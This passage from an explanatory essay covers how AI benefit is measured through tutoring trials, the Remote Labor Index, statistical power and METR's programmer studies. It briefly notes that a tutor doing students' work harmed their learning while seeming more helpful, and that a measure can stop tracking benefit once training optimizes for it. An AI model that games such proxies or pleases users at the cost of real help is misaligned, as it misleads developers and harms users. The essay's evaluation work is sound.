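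An AI tutor can harm students by doing their work for them. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. A version that gave only hints avoided the harm. A student in the middle of a problem set would probably have rated the unrestricted version as more helpful, and it was more helpful in the literal sense of the word.

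Averaging the gains in Sierra Leone and Tennessee would be meaningless, because the students, the lessons in the control groups and the teacher's role all differed. A developer who claims that a tutor raises grades has to say for which students and in what kind of class, and a threshold such as "a gain of at least 0.1 standard deviations" needs the same details.

### The Remote Labor Index

Some work has a customer who pays for it, and this provides a natural standard. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's:

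score = projects on which the agent's work is at least as good / all projects

The standard for passing each project is therefore work that someone bought. When the index appeared, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Just over a year later, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The score counts ties as successes, so an agent that scored 50% would still be somewhat behind the professionals unless ties were very rare.

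A client can turn the score into a threshold of their own. Suppose that an acceptable result saves ten hours of work, that checking takes one hour whether or not the result is acceptable, and that the client does the work in the usual way if it isn't. Using the agent saves time on average when

share of acceptable results > hours spent checking / hours saved by an acceptable result

In this case the share has to exceed 10%. With an agent that passed 2.5% of the time, the client would have lost 45 minutes per project. With the newer agent, which passes 41.3% of the time, they would save a little over three hours. If checking took five hours, as it might for a long financial model, the threshold would be 50% and even the newer agent would lose the client time.

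The index comes closer to measuring benefit than an approval rating does, since the agent has to deliver a finished piece of work. But it measures the work, not what happens to the client. It also leaves out the user's part in the process, where most of the help was lost in the medical study. The score therefore overstates how well a client will do if they can't explain what they want or can't tell a good result from a bad one.

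### The price of measuring outcomes

All of these studies took much longer than an A/B test, and AI products changed while they were under way.

| Study | What people used | When | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
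| Google and Fab AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3.0 Pro | October to December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Two school years, 2024 to 2026 | August 2026 |

Google replaced the model with a newer version six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. Its researchers chose to allow this because an ordinary classroom would also get the update. In Tennessee, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, during the second year, and later redesigned it to start automatically because students weren't asking for help. The participant in METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to still cite its result three months later.

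Outcomes are also noisy, so a trial large enough to compare a product with nothing may be far too small to compare two checkpoints. Suppose that 44% of people choose the right level of medical care with the current model and 47% would with a new one. A developer would need about 3,400 responses for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, nearly six times as many as each group in the medical study provided. The Sierra Leone trial had 1,763 students, but it randomized whole classrooms, so its confidence interval was wide, from 0.027 to 0.488 standard deviations. A developer that required an effect of at least 0.1 standard deviations couldn't have claimed to meet that threshold, because the one-sided lower bound was only about 0.06.

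Each outcome also measures only part of the benefit. Time to finish a task is easy to compare, but some programmers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, also differed when they used AI. Others had started to choose different tasks. A programmer who spends the same number of hours on more valuable work has benefited, but completion times don't measure that benefit. And much of what people ask an assistant for, such as a birthday poem or a conversation about a bad day, has no agreed outcome to measure.

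Developers can't run such a trial on every checkpoint, but they can run one on a major release and use it to test their quicker measures. If users of one version make better decisions while users of another give more thumbs up, votes are a poor guide to benefit for that kind of request. Developers need to repeat the comparison periodically, because a measure that tracked benefit for one model may stop doing so after training optimizes for it.

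METR is considering several ways to keep its measurements usable, all of which have drawbacks. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade keen AI users to take part, but they cost more per hour. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from withholding the ones where AI helps most, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. METR could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would solve part of the problem with tasks, but it would need more people to detect the same effect, and those who rely on AI most would be even less willing to risk having to work without it.
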